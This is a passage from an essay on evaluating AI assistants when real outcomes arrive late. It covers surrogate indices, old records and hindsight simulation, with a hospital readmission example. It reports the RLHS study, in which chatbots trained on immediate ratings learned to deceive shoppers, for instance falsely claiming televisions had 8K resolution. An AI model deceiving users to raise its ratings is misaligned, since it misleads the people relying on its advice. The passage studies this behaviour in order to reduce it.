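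Online companies have tested early signals far more often than hospitals have. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) compares the index's predictions with the results two months into randomised experiments at Netflix. The two agreed about 95% of the time on whether there was a statistically significant effect, but predicting "no significant effect" every time would have been right about 79% of the time.

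*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most participants said that short-term and long-term effects are rarely in opposite directions. They often found it hard to do better than measuring the outcome of interest over a shorter period. For the hospital, that would mean counting readmissions in the first week.

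The exceptions are more worrying for a hospital. Facebook turned off some of its filters for low-quality content, such as clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube lowered the ranking of sensationalist videos, viewing time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in the comparison group. In both cases, the early effect of changing quality was the opposite of the later one. Discharge advice that rightly sends patients back to the hospital early can likewise look worse at first.

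Participants also warned that early signals can perform poorly for radical changes to a product, and that an index learned from one kind of experiment may mislead when applied to another. One participant described how a company can make a signal less reliable by trying to raise it. If activity on day 7 has usually predicted activity on day 60, the company could send every user a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 would rise, but it would no longer predict activity on day 60 as it had before.

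Signals learned from old data can also be confounded, for example because people with more free time are more active both now and later. In a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, methods that relied on ordinary data instead of randomisation often gave biased estimates of long-term effects, and sometimes got the direction wrong. The workshop therefore preferred signals learned from experiments. But learning an index from experiments alone takes at least as many long experiments as the index has components. A hospital might run a handful of experiments a year. Large platforms run 10,000 to more than 100,000, and many still have too few long ones.

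Sigerson and colleagues, writing as practitioners about online services, conclude that there is "no substitute" for a well-run long-term experiment. They acknowledge that systematic public evidence on how effects change over time is scarce. In medicine, early signs may be better understood because researchers can study how they relate to the disease, but a misleading sign could also do far more harm than a poor film recommendation.

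### Old records

Training and testing a judge on old records avoids the wait, but only for advice that patients have already received. Suppose an assistant starts advising patients to send a photograph of their wound every evening. If none of the hospital's 10,000 past patients received this advice, the judge's estimate of its effect has to be based on advice that seems similar. If 20 of them did, the hospital would expect about two readmissions among those 20, too few to tell whether the advice helps. More old records from hospitals with the same practices would add many patients but almost none who received the new advice.

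An assistant can recommend a familiar action in new words. It may explain a follow-up appointment in a way that no doctor has, but if the advice's effect comes mainly from the patient attending, thousands of old records are relevant. A judge that breaks advice into familiar parts like this can evaluate new combinations of them, as long as the parts don't affect one another much. That assumption fails for two familiar medicines that are dangerous together.

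Old records also suffer from selective labels. Sigerson and colleagues point out that platforms usually stop experiments early when the results are obviously bad, so their long-term data come mainly from changes that seemed harmless or helpful. The platforms therefore have to assume that early signals predict long-term outcomes as well for harmful changes as for helpful ones.

### Simulated consequences

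If nobody has tried an action, a model could simulate what would happen. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *RLHS* with chatbots that advise people on shopping, restaurants and online courses. They started from the premise that people often rate advice before they know how it turned out. A chatbot trained on such ratings learns to make people optimistic, whether or not the advice is good.

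In the shopping task, the chatbot sees a table with the features and prices of three products. The shopper can't see all of it and has to ask. A shopper who wants a television with 8K resolution, for example, talks to the chatbot and then chooses a product or none. In ordinary training, the evaluator rates the conversation at this point. In hindsight simulation, a language model first simulates the outcome, such as whether the television turns out to have 8K resolution, and then the evaluator gives a rating. Training therefore rewards the chatbot for advice that seems good in hindsight.

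For most of the training, a larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated both the shopper and the world. The researchers collected 10,000 training comparisons for each task. When they trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while the real value of the purchases fell. In one example, the chatbot falsely claimed that two of three televisions had 8K resolution. After training with hindsight, it told the shopper that none of them did.

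The researchers then tested the chatbots on 200 people, who rated the advice twice, before and after learning whether their purchase met their needs:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value of the choice (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Buyers who regretted their choice | 64% | 23% |

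A judge that imitated the first ratings would have found almost no difference between the two chatbots. This is strong evidence that later ratings can reveal faults that immediate ratings miss.

Liang and colleagues also argue that the simulation doesn't have to be accurate to reduce this kind of deception. The simulator isn't given what the chatbot told the shopper, so exaggerating can't improve the simulated result. But a chatbot could still learn to recommend whatever the simulator wrongly predicts will go well. If a simulator of hospital patients overestimated the value of long advice, an assistant trained on it would write long advice without deceiving anyone.

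In the shopping task, the researchers had also prepared a table containing the correct answer, so the simulator didn't need to discover anything about televisions. Nobody has a table of which patients would return after each possible piece of advice. A hospital's simulator would have to learn this from old records, early signs or medical knowledge, and it would have the same gaps as those sources. Simulation can make better use of what a hospital already knows, but only outcomes from real patients can show whether the assumptions behind it are false.

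The study used no real delayed outcomes. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough for complex processes with many stages. Recovery after a hospital stay is one such process. A reasonable test would be to simulate the next 30 days for patients whose recorded outcomes are hidden from the simulator, and check whether it predicts how different advice changes readmissions. Even a simulator that passed would need new outcomes once the assistant started giving unfamiliar advice.

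### Whether the loop escapes the speed limit

Few researchers have argued directly that judges can escape the limit on learning from consequences, so the best case for it has to combine narrower claims. Vernade, György and Mann claim that an algorithm can learn in a fast-changing world despite long delays if the link from early signals to outcomes stays fixed. In their model, the popularity of books changes, but a customer who downloads a book always has the same chance of reading it. The delay then does most of its harm once, while the algorithm learns this chance, instead of after every change. Liang and colleagues claim that hindsight simulation can apply to many fields besides shopping.

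Together, these claims suggest that the hospital could learn much faster. It would use old records to learn what the early signs mean, then evaluate each new assistant by those signs within a week. It could use simulation to catch advice that only sounds good. Real outcomes would still arrive 90 days late, but the hospital would need them only to check the link between early signs and outcomes, which changes slowly. The wait would then delay the discovery of the judge's mistakes without delaying every improvement to the assistant. Neither group claims this much, and nobody appears to have shown that it works for a judge in use.

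Narayanan and Kapoor make the best case that delay still limits learning, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They say that even if AI methods could improve arbitrarily fast, progress would still be slowed by the cycle of building applications, using them and learning from the results. A faster judge speeds up only the building. They also argue that the only sure way to measure how useful an application is in practice is to build it and test it with professionals in realistic conditions. In their view, the easier a task is to measure with a benchmark, the less it tends to resemble complex professional work. The same objection applies to rubrics, because the qualities a judge can easily check may not be the ones that keep patients well.

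The disagreement depends largely on whether the link between early signals and outcomes holds for the actions that developers most want to learn about. To go beyond what doctors already do, an assistant has to suggest new actions, for which old records have the least data and early signals are least tested. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument seems strongest here. They expect societies to refuse, rightly in their view, to let AI developers rapidly scale up experiments on people. That refusal would leave few ways to get the missing evidence.

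But many useful improvements involve no new actions. A hospital could prevent readmissions by giving every patient a medicines check that only some get now. It could use old records to estimate how much the check helps, if it can separate the check's effect from differences between patients. A judge could then reward the check from the first day. The loop can therefore avoid much of the delay for familiar actions, but almost none of it for new actions with distant outcomes.

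| | Outcome within days or weeks | Outcome after months or years |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar action | *Example: a medicines check at discharge.* Old records can train the judge now, and new outcomes soon show whether it still works. | *Example: a standard treatment for high blood pressure.* Old records can train the judge now, but a new fault in it may stay hidden for years. |
| New action | *Example: a new way to train a small AI model.* The developer can run the experiment and update the judge quickly. The main limit is how many experiments it can afford. | *Example: a new treatment meant to prevent strokes.* Early signs and simulations can support a provisional score, but only a long trial can confirm it. |
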